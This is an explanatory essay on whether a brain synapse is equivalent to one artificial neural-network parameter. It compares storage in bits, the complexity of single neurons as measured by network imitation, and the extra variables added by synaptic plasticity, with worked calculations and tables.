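# Is a synapse equivalent to one neural network parameter?

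## What is being equated when a synapse is counted as one parameter?

Artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, take their basic design from the brain. Both consist of many simple units with adjustable connections, and both learn largely by changing the strength of those connections. The connections are synapses in a brain and numbers called parameters in an artificial network, whose size is usually given as its parameter count. A human brain has somewhere between a hundred trillion and a thousand trillion synapses, so if each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is a hundred to a thousand times bigger than a model with a trillion parameters.

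Counting a synapse as one parameter assumes that the two are worth the same. Some critics think a synapse does much more than a parameter, and others suspect it does much less. These views are easier to judge once we know what "worth the same" could mean.

### A neuron with three inputs

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's output fibre, the axon, to synapses, the junctions where it can influence other neurons. At most synapses, the spike can trigger the release of a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire (an excitatory synapse) or less likely to fire (an inhibitory one). The size of this effect is the strength of the synapse, and experience can change it.

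The artificial version replaces all this with arithmetic. For example, a unit might receive three inputs, 1.0, 2.0 and 0.5, and multiply each by a number called a weight. If the weights are 0.6, −0.4 and 1.0, the products are 0.6, −0.8 and 0.5, which add up to 0.3. The unit then adds its own constant, the bias, say 0.1, to get 0.4. A common last step turns negative results into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the output is 0.4.

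This unit has four parameters: three weights and a bias. If the output should have been higher, training might raise the first weight from 0.6 to 0.7, and the same inputs would then give 0.5. Running the unit once takes three multiplications and three additions, or about two operations per weight.

In the analogy with the brain, three neurons have synapses onto a fourth. Their firing rates correspond to the inputs, and the strengths of the synapses correspond to the weights. Neuroscientists call a model neuron like this a point neuron, because it adds up its inputs as if they all arrived at one place. Real synapses are spread along branching dendrites, which may do some computing themselves.

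### How many synapses a brain has

Nobody has counted all the synapses in a human brain, so researchers count them in small samples and multiply. Scientific American's *The 10 Most Mind-Blowing Discoveries About the Brain in 2025* (2025) gives the familiar figures of 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion (10¹⁴) synapses. *Scale of the Human Brain* (2015), by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, estimates 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses. It starts with the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, which has 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴ in total. The neocortex takes up about 80 per cent of the brain's volume but uses only 44 per cent of its energy, so AI Impacts guesses that the whole brain has between 1.3 and 2.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex.

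In estimates of the brain's total synapses, the number of neurons is more certain than the number of synapses per neuron. *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025) defends the neuron count against criticism of its sample size. Synapses per neuron vary widely. Most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have only a handful of synapses each, while a Purkinje cell, also in the cerebellum, can have 200,000. Wikipedia once multiplied the neocortical average of 7,000 by an estimate of the number of neurons in the whole brain and got 7 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which is probably too high.

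Published averages also differ widely. In *On human nanoscale synaptome*, Nowinski (2024) collects figures of 1,000, 10,000 and nearly 30,000 synapses per neuron, then halves the product of neurons and synapses per neuron, reasoning that every synapse belongs to two neurons. Halving is wrong if the figure includes only incoming synapses, so estimates can differ by a factor of two depending on how synapses per neuron are defined. Many microscope studies count spines, the small knobs on dendrites that carry most excitatory synapses. According to *Spatially targeted inhibitory rhythms differentially affect neuronal integration*, these counts may include only a third of the synapses, because they miss spines that point towards or away from the viewer.

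The number of synapses per neuron also differs between species. In a 2021 study described by the University of Chicago, Gregg Wildenberg and colleagues reconstructed 107 neurons from the primary visual cortex of macaques and 81 similar neurons from mice. The macaque neurons received two to five times fewer synapses than the mouse neurons. The team then trained artificial networks with a penalty representing the energy synapses use, and found that larger networks developed sparser connections. This may explain why the macaque's larger brain has fewer synapses per neuron.

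This is not a general rule about primates, though. According to *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque*, mouse neurons have more spines than those in macaque visual cortex but fewer than those in macaque prefrontal cortex. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* gives a figure of about 8,000 synapses for a mouse neuron in the upper cortical layers and cites estimates three to four times higher for humans. The calculations below use 10¹⁴ synapses, a round and rather low figure.

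### Storage, operations and learning

Someone who equates a synapse with a parameter may mean that the two store about the same amount of information, that using either one once takes about the same number of operations, or that each counts as one quantity that learning sets.

Storage, computation and learning can be separated even in a computer. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small fraction of its parameters on each piece of text, yet *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) notes that such models keep nearly all of their capacity for knowledge. A parameter that isn't used on a given text still stores something but requires no operations. Conversely, a weight that an engineer fixes by hand requires a multiplication at every use, though training never changes it.

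Writers on AI equate synapses with parameters in different senses, often without saying which. Under one half-joking scheme, a billion parameters equal one honeybee, because a honeybee has about a billion synapses in its forebrain. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, is then a 175-bee model. The loose justification is that a synapse and a parameter store similar amounts of information. A synapse's strength holds about five recoverable bits, and engineers can compress a parameter to eight bits, or even four, without losing much.

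Comparisons between models and individual brain regions depend on the learning version, in which an extra synapse improves a brain about as much as an extra parameter improves a model. Suppose the cortex has 16 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each. It then has 16 trillion "parameters", and the areas most involved in language have several hundred billion of them, about as many as the largest language models of 2022. That similarity is a reason to expect those models to handle language roughly as well as people do only if the learning version is true, which bits per synapse can't show. The inputs are also uncertain, since 16 trillion is about a ninth of the 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses that AI Impacts gives for the neocortex.

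*Parameter vs Synapse?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, is about operations. It starts from the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of how much computing a brain needs, which he made by comparing the retina with programs that detect edges in images. The questioner objects that programmers wrote those programs by hand, and that hand-written code may need far less computation than a network that has to learn the task. If each synapse is counted as one parameter, Moravec's estimates are more than a million times too low. The retina alone, with about ten billion synapses, would match the largest networks that the questioner thought people could train at the time. One reply argues instead that only details that change when the next neuron fires can matter, so a single bit of resolution per synapse might be more than enough.

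Storage is where the equation has its best case, because there researchers have numbers for both sides.

### Bits per synapse

How much a synapse can store depends on how many different strengths it can take and how precisely the brain sets them. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) measures this precision using the occasional cases where one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses have had the same history of spikes on either side, so if that history determines strength, they should be equally strong. Any difference between them shows how imprecisely the strength is set.

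The team worked from electron-microscope reconstructions of the hippocampus, a region important for new memories, in three rats. They estimated each synapse's strength from the volume of its spine head, which correlates closely with strength. They found 17 usable pairs, and the spine heads in each pair were nearly the same size, with a median coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 0.083. Two spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites were no more alike than random spines, with a coefficient of variation of 0.39.

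Across the whole sample, the largest spine head had 60 times the volume of the smallest. So how many distinguishable sizes fit into a 60-fold range, if each has a blur of 8.3 per cent? Bartol and colleagues spaced the sizes so that an ideal observer would tell neighbours apart 69 per cent of the time, a common threshold in perception research:

N = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

The 69 per cent threshold corresponds to 1.015 standard deviations. Twenty-six sizes give log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76 per cent lowers these only slightly, to 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

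A single spike isn't enough to measure this value, because synapses often release no neurotransmitter when a spike arrives. If the release probability is one in ten, measuring the value to a precision of 8.3 per cent requires averaging over about 1,300 spikes, which takes about 22 minutes at one spike per second.

The estimate has since come down a little. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) re-examined the same hippocampal tissue and found a weakness in the older method, which assumed that spine sizes fill the whole range without gaps. Adding one very large spine from another data set raised the old count from 26 sizes to 39. The new method sorts the spines into bins as wide as the measured imprecision, now 0.12, so the same outlier adds just one bin. The new method gives 24 sizes, with a standard error of about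 5. If synapses used all 24 equally often, each would hold log₂ 24 = 4.59 bits. Because they don't use them quite equally, the entropy of the observed distribution is 4.1 bits (the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the bins, where p is the share of spines in each).

Other synapses hold less information. Bromer, Bartol and colleagues (*Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses*, 2018) applied the 2015 method to a neighbouring part of the rat hippocampus and got 2.7 bits, which rose to 3.7 within half an hour of stimulation that strengthens synapses. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* used the newer binning and found five sizes and 2 bits for unstimulated synapses there. The familiar "about five bits" is therefore the top of a range from one region of the rat brain, and applying it to the human neocortex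 is extrapolation.

These figures also leave out the information stored in a synapse's location. A brain can grow a synapse in one place or another, and *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* counts that choice as storage. If an axon could connect at any of 1,000 sites, the choice of site alone could store up to ten bits. In an ordinary artificial network, the designer lays out the connections in advance, so a weight's position stores no information about the data.

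### Bits per parameter

Researchers can measure how much a language model can store by training it on more random data than it can memorise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on random strings of 64 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704. The team counted as memorised the bits saved by using the trained model to encode the strings. As they added strings, the total saving grew and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

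Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues treat their capacity estimate as a lower bound because training may not find the best possible weights.

Most other measurements are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) sums up the literature as 2 to 4 bits per parameter, with the low end from Allen-Zhu and Li, who used invented facts instead of random strings. Their figure drops to 1 bit for facts that a model has seen only 100 times in training, and to about 0.7 when the parameters are compressed to four bits each. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter, as a lower bound, for a small set of extra weights trained on top of an existing model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds only about 0.8 when the model has to memorise a random label for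 each example. The number of bits per parameter therefore depends on the data, on how long training runs, and on what counts as remembering.

### Comparing the totals

The figures of 4.7 bits per synapse and 3.6 bits per parameter measure different things. Bartol and colleagues' 4.7 is a possible capacity, based on how many synaptic states can be told apart with an electron microscope. Morris and colleagues' 3.6 is the amount of data that went into a working model and that the model could then help reproduce. If parameters were also measured by their distinct states, a 16-bit parameter could hold up to 16 bits. Applying Morris and colleagues' method to a brain would require teaching an animal random strings until it could learn no more, then dividing the amount it had stored by its number of synapses.

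That experiment would probably give less than 4.7 bits, unless synapses also store memories in something other than their size. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity* treats the count of states as an upper bound that only an observer with direct access to the synapses could be sure of reaching, because a real network has to retrieve its memories through spikes. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities*, from 2025, offers a framework for calculating the difference in one simple type of memory network, and says that no such framework existed before.

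With that warning, here are the totals for 10¹⁴ synapses and for a model with 10¹² parameters.

| What is counted | Bits each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses, Bartol and colleagues | 4.7 | 59 terabytes |
| Synapses, Samavat and colleagues | 4.1 | 51 terabytes |
| Synapses, Bromer and colleagues, unstimulated | 2.7 | 34 terabytes |
| Parameters, Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 0.45 terabytes |
| Parameters, Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 0.25 terabytes |
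| Parameters, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 0.1 terabytes |

Using the highest estimates of bits per synapse and bits per parameter, the brain could store about 130 times as much as the model. It has 100 times as many synapses as the model has parameters, and each synapse could hold about 1.3 times as many bits as a parameter. That 1.3 falls to roughly one half with the lowest synapse estimate (2 bits) and the highest parameter estimate, and rises to roughly six with the highest synapse estimate and the lowest parameter estimate. For storage alone, one parameter per synapse is therefore a reasonable approximation, and the number of synapses is at least as uncertain as the number of bits each one holds.

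## Does a cortical neuron compute more than a weighted sum of its inputs?

The effect of one synapse may depend on the activity of neighbouring synapses, so operations can't be counted one synapse at a time, as bits can. Point neurons have no such interactions, but cortical neurons do, and simulations show that a single cortical neuron can solve problems that no weighted sum can. It is much less clear how many parameters are needed to match such a neuron. Published imitations of the same simulated neuron range from about five thousand to about ten million parameters.

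### How synapses influence their neighbours

Most excitatory synapses in the cortex release glutamate, which acts mainly on two kinds of receptor. AMPA receptors open when glutamate binds to them, whatever the voltage. NMDA receptors also need the voltage to rise, because magnesium ions plug most of their channels while the dendrite is at rest, at about −70 millivolts. One active synapse raises the local voltage only slightly, but several close together can raise it enough to unplug one another's NMDA receptors. Their combined effect is then larger than the sum of their separate effects. NMDA currents also last for tens of milliseconds, so the inputs don't have to arrive at exactly the same moment.

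### Imitating one neuron

*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, 2021) measured how complex a cortical neuron is by training artificial networks to imitate it and looking for the smallest ones that succeeded. The paper is also the first chapter of Beniaguev's thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023).

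The neuron was itself a computer model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. Pyramidal cells are the most common excitatory neurons in the cortex. The model divides the dendrites into 639 segments, each with one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse, for a total of 1,278 inputs. The team fed these inputs random spikes, at rates meant to resemble 8,000 excitatory synapses each firing once a second and 2,000 inhibitory ones each firing four times a second. The modeled neuron fired about once a second. The training data covered more than 200 hours of simulated time.

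A network had to predict from the recent input whether the neuron would fire in each millisecond. Beniaguev and colleagues scored these predictions by AUC (area under the curve) rather than by the share that were correct, because only about one millisecond in a thousand contains a spike, and a network that never predicted one would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. The AUC is the probability that the network rates a spike as more likely in a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than in a randomly chosen one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. They accepted a network as a good imitation if it scored at least 0.9910, which means it ranked at most nine in a thousand such pairs wrongly.

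They trained 137 networks, 75 to imitate the full neuron and 62 to imitate a version without NMDA receptors, varying the number of layers, the number of units in each layer and how far back in time the input reached. Imitating the full neuron took five to eight layers. Without NMDA receptors, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. They also tried the method on a simple point neuron with 100 synapses, which a single hidden unit imitated with an AUC of 0.9973.

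A smaller experiment suggests what the extra units do. The team put nine NMDA synapses on one branch of a simulated mouse neuron, and a network with four hidden units could reproduce the branch's effect. One of the four units responded most strongly when the synapses became active in sequence from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. A point neuron with nine equal weights would respond the same way to that sequence and its reverse.

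### Counting the parameters

Readers often sum up the 2021 result as "one neuron equals 1,000 artificial ones", because the network has seven layers of 128 units, or 896 units in total. To compare synapses with parameters, we need the number of weights instead.

The seven-layer network looks back 153 milliseconds, and each layer has a separate weight for every millisecond that it covers. The first layer connects 1,278 inputs to 128 units, which takes 163,584 weights per millisecond. Each later layer connects 128 units to 128 units, which takes 16,384. Accuracy depended little on how the 153 milliseconds were split between layers. If the first layer covers 51 milliseconds and the other six cover 18 each (each overlaps the one before by a millisecond), the total is:

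163,584 × 51 + 6 × 16,384 × 18 ≈ 10.1 million

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) also puts the network at around 10 million parameters. That is about 1,000 parameters for each of the 10,000 synapses the input was meant to resemble, or about 7,900 for each of the 1,278 inputs the network had.

Neither number is a fair measure of a synapse, as the same arithmetic shows for the simpler neurons.

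| Simulated neuron | Network that imitates it | Weights | Weights per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point neuron, 100 inputs | 1 hidden unit, 80 ms of input | 8,000 | 80 |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors, 1,278 inputs | 1 hidden layer of 128 units, 43 ms | 7.0 million | 5,500 |
| Layer 5 cell with NMDA receptors, 1,278 inputs | 7 layers of 128 units, 153 ms | 10.1 million | 7,900 |

The point neuron has one strength per synapse by construction, but the network that imitates it has 80 weights per synapse. The network needs them to track, millisecond by millisecond, how the effect of a spike fades, which the point neuron's equation does with one number for the whole cell. Most of the ten million weights in the cortical neuron's network are there for a similar reason. Without NMDA receptors, the cortical neuron can be imitated by a network with one layer instead of seven, but that network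 still has more than two thirds as many weights.

Beniaguev, Segev and London presented their network as an upper bound on the size needed. In their 2020 preprint, they wrote that a much smaller network might do as well and that their training might have missed it. In the 2021 version, they added that the bound might be fairly tight, since their method had found a tiny network for the point neuron.

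That bound turned out to be very loose. Spieler and colleagues fitted the same data with the Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron, a model built more like a real neuron. It has about 20 memory units, whose values fade over time as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a cell. Every millisecond, a small network combines the new input with the memory units and updates them. Because the memory units retain information about earlier inputs, the model doesn't need separate weights for each past millisecond. It passed the 2021 threshold with about 53,000 parameters.

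The team then added branches, which sum neighbouring inputs before the small network combines them. This reduced the parameter count to 8,104. The smallest version reported had 5,329 parameters, about 1,900 times fewer than ten million and roughly four per input, and reached an AUC of 0.9915. Simple sums were enough within a branch, but the model did worse when the team scrambled which inputs shared a branch. Most of the important nonlinearity therefore seems to be in how the network combines the branches.

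Even four parameters per input overstates what each synapse adds. The smallest version has 45 branches with 65 connections each, so 2,925 of its parameters are weights of single connections (many inputs connect more than once). The other 2,400 or so describe the neuron as a whole. If a neuron with 10,000 synapses needed one weight per synapse and the same 2,400 shared parameters, it would have about 12,400 parameters, or 1.24 per synapse. This is an extrapolation, because the data have only 1,278 separate inputs, but it shows how much the answer depends on whether the extra parameters are assigned to the synapse or to the cell.

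Some extra parameters are necessary. Spieler and colleagues also fitted a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which is a point neuron whose summed input fades over time. It has 1,280 parameters, one per input plus two. Its AUC was 0.9117, meaning that it ranked about 88 pairs in a thousand wrongly, roughly ten times as many as the small branched model.

### Which of these numbers does learning set?

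If "one parameter per synapse" is a claim about learning, most of the weights in these imitations shouldn't count. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that learning would mainly change the input layer of their network, where the synapses are. The deeper weights would stay fixed, because they describe how this type of cell responds to its synapses. A brain made of such cells would have a lot of fixed structure between its adjustable connections.

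The input layer overcounts too. With the split used above, it has 6,528 weights for each input, but strengthening one synapse would change all of that input's weights together. The paper notes, however, that some forms of plasticity act on a whole branch or a whole cell and might alter the deeper layers.

*A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation* (Bicknell and Häusser, 2021) shows in simulations that changing only synaptic weights can be enough for a single neuron to learn computations that normally take a network. The neuron's dendrites made each weight more useful without adding parameters to learn.

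### Is a neuron that is hard to imitate a powerful one?

Segev's group has since used imitation to compare species. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*, trained three-layer networks of a fixed size on 12 simulated rat neurons and 12 simulated human ones. They turned the error into a Functional Complexity Index:

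FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

The denominator equals 2, so the index is 0 when the AUC is 0.999 and 1 when the AUC is 0.9. For one human cell from layers 2 and 3, the AUC was 0.99277, so 1000 × (1 − AUC) is 7.23 and its logarithm is 0.86. Dividing by 2 gives an index of 0.43, the highest of the 24 values. The human cells ranged from 0.31 to 0.43 and the rat cells from 0.19 to 0.25.

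The index measures how badly a network of one size does, not how big a network the neuron needs, so a value twice as high doesn't mean twice as many parameters. The three-layer networks scored above 0.9910 on all 24 cells. This doesn't contradict the five to eight layers reported in 2021, because the new models have simpler dendrites and a different test set, but it shows that the number of layers depends on the details of the test.

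According to BFHU's press release about the study, *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell* (2026), a neuron that is harder to imitate is more computationally powerful. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, had already objected to this inference in 2021, when readers were deriving a ratio of 1,000 to one from the first study.

Irving's first complaint was that nobody had tested how many biological neurons it takes to imitate one artificial unit. An artificial unit passes on a precise number at every step, for example, and a cell that fires once a second can't do that alone. If the imitation takes many biological neurons, then the 1,000 partly reflects how badly each kind of system imitates the other. Irving thought this could easily account for a factor of ten. The ELM neuron is stronger evidence for this than a reverse test might have been, because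 choosing a better model to imitate the biological neuron cut the number of parameters by a factor of more than a thousand.

Irving also saw no reason for the ratio to stay at 1,000 when many neurons work together. An artificial network that replaces a whole circuit has to match what the circuit does, but may not have to match every spike of every cell. It is easy to construct cases in which the ratio falls towards one as the circuit grows. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) describes networks of ELM neurons in which the number of neurons and the number of memory units per neuron can vary separately. That study is about how neurons should connect to sensory input, but researchers could use the same set-up to measure how many simple neurons it takes to replace one complex one.

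The experiment is weak evidence for the 1,000-to-one reading, because almost everything in biology is hard to simulate. Predicting where a falling leaf will land also takes a lot of computing, even though the leaf isn't a computer. The argument in favour of the reading is that one artificial unit could have been enough, which would have nearly ruled out the idea that biological neurons are more powerful. After going through these arguments, the person who had suggested a factor of up to 1,000 in an online discussion of the study settled on a guess of about ten.

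### Does the brain use the complexity?

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects that much of a neuron's complexity does nothing useful. Byrnes compares neurons with transistors. A transistor in a digital chip acts as an on-off switch, but even a first approximation of the physical device takes three equations with 22 parameters. A network trained to imitate the device would have to learn all of that detail, even though it doesn't make the chip more powerful. Similarly, a neuron's dendrites might contribute little more than a few AND and OR operations. Byrnes applies this argument mainly to the cortex and thalamus, and thinks that a microscopic worm, which has very few neurons, may well need every quirk of each one.

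The 2021 study gives Byrnes some support. Even the ten-million-weight network ran about 2,000 times faster than the biophysical simulation, so much of the physical detail doesn't affect when the neuron fires.

*What can a neuron compute* (2026), a preprint from the Hebrew University, presents TwinProp, a method that uses an artificial network as a stand-in for a detailed model of a neuron. Artificial networks are usually trained with backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each of the network's parameters would alter its output. The stand-in let the researchers do the same for the strengths and positions of the synapses on a simulated rat layer 5 cell.

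The trained cell classified images and sounds much more accurately than point neurons did. It also solved 10-bit parity, which means determining whether an odd or even number of ten inputs are on. No weighted sum with a threshold can do this, because turning on a given input always pushes the sum in the same direction, while in parity the right direction depends on all the other inputs. Removing the NMDA effects and other nonlinearities, or collapsing the dendrites, markedly reduced the cell's performance.

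I think this rules out the strongest version of the transistor argument, in which the extra complexity is useless, but it doesn't show that brains use that complexity. A transistor can amplify a radio signal, yet digital chips don't use that ability. A living neuron also can't use backpropagation through a stand-in, so it would have to find good strengths and positions in some other way. Even when the cell was solving parity, training adjusted only a strength and a position for each synapse, not thousands of separate weights.

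Some evidence also suggests that neurons stay close to a weighted sum under normal conditions. In *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions* (2018), Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues gave a simulated neuron from layers 2 and 3 input like that it might receive in a living animal. A linear sum of the inputs followed by a single nonlinearity predicted the voltage at the cell body with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Beniaguev and colleagues respond that earlier studies of this kind either used less varied input than real neurons receive or didn't try to predict spikes to the millisecond.

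On the 2021 data, a linear sum does noticeably worse. The simplest model that Spieler and colleagues tried, with one memory unit and no nonlinear mixing of inputs, had a typical voltage error of 1.60 millivolts, against 0.66 for the small branched model. Some of the disagreement may come from the cells, since layer 5 neurons have long dendrites that give separate branches more room to interact, and some from the input, which was random in the 2021 study. Both sides also compare one model with another, and a living neuron does things that neither simulation includes, such as changing which genes it expresses in response to activity.

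## What do plasticity, neuromodulators and glia add to a synapse?

In the simulations so far, each synapse had one strength, which stayed the same while the neuron was working. In a living brain, the strength can change from one spike to the next, and two equally strong synapses can respond differently to the same experience. Some chemicals also change thousands of synapses at once. One number therefore can't fully describe a synapse. How many more numbers we should count for each synapse depends largely on whether it has its own or shares them with others.

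### A burst of three spikes

A spike uses up some of the neurotransmitter that a synapse has ready for release, so a second spike soon afterwards may have a smaller effect. The first spike also leaves calcium behind, which makes the next release more likely. Neuroscientists call these two effects depression and facilitation, and together they make up short-term plasticity. The usual way to describe them is the Tsodyks–Markram model. Yu, Tsodyks and colleagues (2025), in *Interactions between long- and short-term synaptic plasticity transform temporal neural representations*, write the effect of the nth spike as:

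effect = ω × uₙ × xₙ

Here x is the share of neurotransmitter still available, and u measures how much facilitation has built up. Both start at 1, so the first spike has an effect of ω. If the next spike comes after a gap of Δt, the new values are:

uₙ₊₁ = 1 + uₙ (1 − U) exp(−Δt/τf)

xₙ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−Δt/τr) + xₙ (1 − U uₙ) exp(−Δt/τr)

The model has two variables, u and x, and four constants. The constant ω is the overall scale, U is the fraction of the supply that the first spike uses, τf sets how quickly facilitation fades, and τr sets how quickly the supply recovers.

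*Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity Makes Neurons Sensitive to the Distribution of Presynaptic Population* (Tauffer and Kumar, 2021) uses U = 0.7, τf = 50 milliseconds and τr = 200 milliseconds for an example of a depressing synapse. Suppose ω is 1 and three spikes arrive 20 milliseconds apart. The first spike uses 70 per cent of the supply. By the second, the supply has recovered from 30 to 37 per cent and u has risen to 1.20, so the effect is 1.20 × 0.37, or 0.44. The paper's facilitating synapse (U = 0.1, τf = 200 milliseconds, τr = 50 milliseconds) gets stronger during the same burst.

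| | Spike 1 | Spike 2 | Spike 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressing synapse: u | 1 | 1.20 | 1.24 |
| Depressing synapse: x | 1 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| **Depressing synapse: effect** | 1 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Facilitating synapse: u | 1 | 1.81 | 2.48 |
| Facilitating synapse: x | 1 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| **Facilitating synapse: effect** | 1 | 1.69 | 2.09 |

Each new effect takes about a dozen additions and multiplications, plus two exponentials. With a fixed strength, a spike takes a single addition.

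That is within the range that two researchers suggested, from intuition, to Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who was estimating how much computing a brain does. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone, then at Google DeepMind, guessed 10 to 100 operations for each spike through a synapse. He could imagine a synapse with dozens of internal states, but thought that thousands of operations per spike would be very strange, because a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms and each is somewhat random. He added that better instruments might reveal more complicated logic at synapses than anyone can now measure. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019*, Pearlmutter, a computer scientist, estimated 1 to 100 low-precision operations per spike, since a synapse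 probably stores very little about its own state.

### How many of the constants does learning set?

A dozen operations per spike don't imply a dozen parameters per synapse, because synapses may share parameters. If τf were the same at every synapse, for example, it would be only one parameter for the whole brain.

Yu and colleagues tested what a neuron gains when it can learn all four constants separately for each synapse. They gave a simulated neuron 100 inputs, each of which fired a set number of spikes at random times within half a second. The neuron had to fire in response to some patterns and stay silent for others. With one fixed strength per synapse, it could learn about 3.3 patterns per input, however many spikes each input fired. When training could adjust all four constants, it learned about twice as many, roughly as many as a neuron with two ordinary weights per input. When training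 could adjust only ω, the advantage disappeared.

So the four learned constants gave a synapse about as much capacity as two parameters. A more complex synapse might have more. Yu and colleagues also tested an idealised synapse with a separate weight for each successive spike, and its capacity kept growing with the number of spikes.

The extra constants also let the neuron learn a task that it couldn't learn with fixed strengths. Each input fired twice, and the neuron had to respond when the spikes were 20 milliseconds apart but not when they were 10 milliseconds apart. With fixed strengths, the effects of the two spikes always add up to a higher peak when the gap is shorter, so the neuron can't respond to the longer gap alone. With short-term plasticity, an excitatory synapse can recover faster than an inhibitory one, and excitation then outweighs inhibition only after the longer gap.

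It isn't clear that brains tune short-term plasticity this finely. It varies between synapses, even those from the same sending neuron, and it can change when a synapse strengthens. But experiments have given conflicting results about the direction of that change, and nobody has found a rule that governs it.

Many models use far fewer numbers. *Exact neural mass model for synaptic-based working memory* (2020) and *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026) each use one u and one x per neuron. If a neuron's outgoing synapses have the same constants, they also have the same u and x, because these variables depend only on that neuron's spikes. For a neuron with 10,000 outgoing synapses, two shared variables add 0.0002 numbers per synapse.

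### Keeping old memories

Short-term plasticity fades within seconds. Over months and years, new memories overwrite old ones stored at the same synapse. The more easily a synapse changes, the better it records new memories and the sooner it loses them.

Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, propose that synapses get round this with a chain of hidden variables. They compare the chain to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level in the first beaker is the strength of the synapse, and learning adds or removes liquid there. The liquid then spreads through narrower and narrower tubes into larger and larger beakers. It can also flow back, so after a new memory disturbs the first beaker, the others pull it part of the way back towards its old level. For each beaker k:

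Cₖ dhₖ/dt = gₖ₋₁ (hₖ₋₁ − hₖ) + gₖ (hₖ₊₁ − hₖ)

Here h is the level relative to its resting value, C is the size of the beaker, and g is the width of the tube to the next one. For the first beaker, learning replaces the first term. C doubles at each step and g halves, so each beaker responds about four times more slowly than the one before. With m beakers, the slowest timescale is roughly 2^(2m+1) steps. If one memory arrives every minute, that is about eight and a half hours for four beakers and about 64 years for twelve.

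To measure capacity, Benna and Fusi imagine a stream of random memories, each of which strengthens or weakens every synapse at random. An ideal observer, who can read the strengths of all N synapses, then looks for the trace of one old memory. The trace's signal-to-noise ratio starts out proportional to √N. In the best earlier models, this ratio falls as 1/t, where t is the number of memories stored since, so the trace can no longer be detected after about √N memories. In the chain, the ratio falls only as 1/√t, so the trace lasts for about N memories, or more exactly N/log N. A synapse with a single two-valued variable does worse than either. It keeps about log N memories if it changes easily, or √N if it changes rarely, but then it records very little of each one.

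With N = 10¹⁴ synapses, as in a human brain, √N is ten million and N/log N is about three trillion. These formulas leave out constant factors, so only the rough sizes are meaningful. Benna and Fusi put the improvement at a factor of almost ten million, ignoring the logarithm. Including it gives a factor of a few hundred thousand.

The chain makes room for more memories by keeping a fainter trace of each, not by storing hundreds of thousands of times more bits in a synapse. The observer reads only the first beaker. In one of the simulations, its level could take 35 values, which is at most log₂ 35, or 5.1 bits, close to the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues estimated from the sizes of real synapses.

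The hidden variables matter more for learning. In another simulation, Benna and Fusi strengthened one synapse five times and then weakened it once, and strengthened a second synapse 50 times and then weakened it twice. Both ended up about equally strong. The first stayed weakened, but the second soon recovered because liquid flowed back from its later beakers. Experiments have found that real synapses also become harder to weaken after being strengthened many times in a row.

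Behavioural timescale plasticity also seems to require something besides synaptic strength. In the mouse hippocampus, one long-lasting electrical event in a neuron's dendrites can strengthen synapses that were active several seconds earlier, so some trace of that activity must have lasted until the event.

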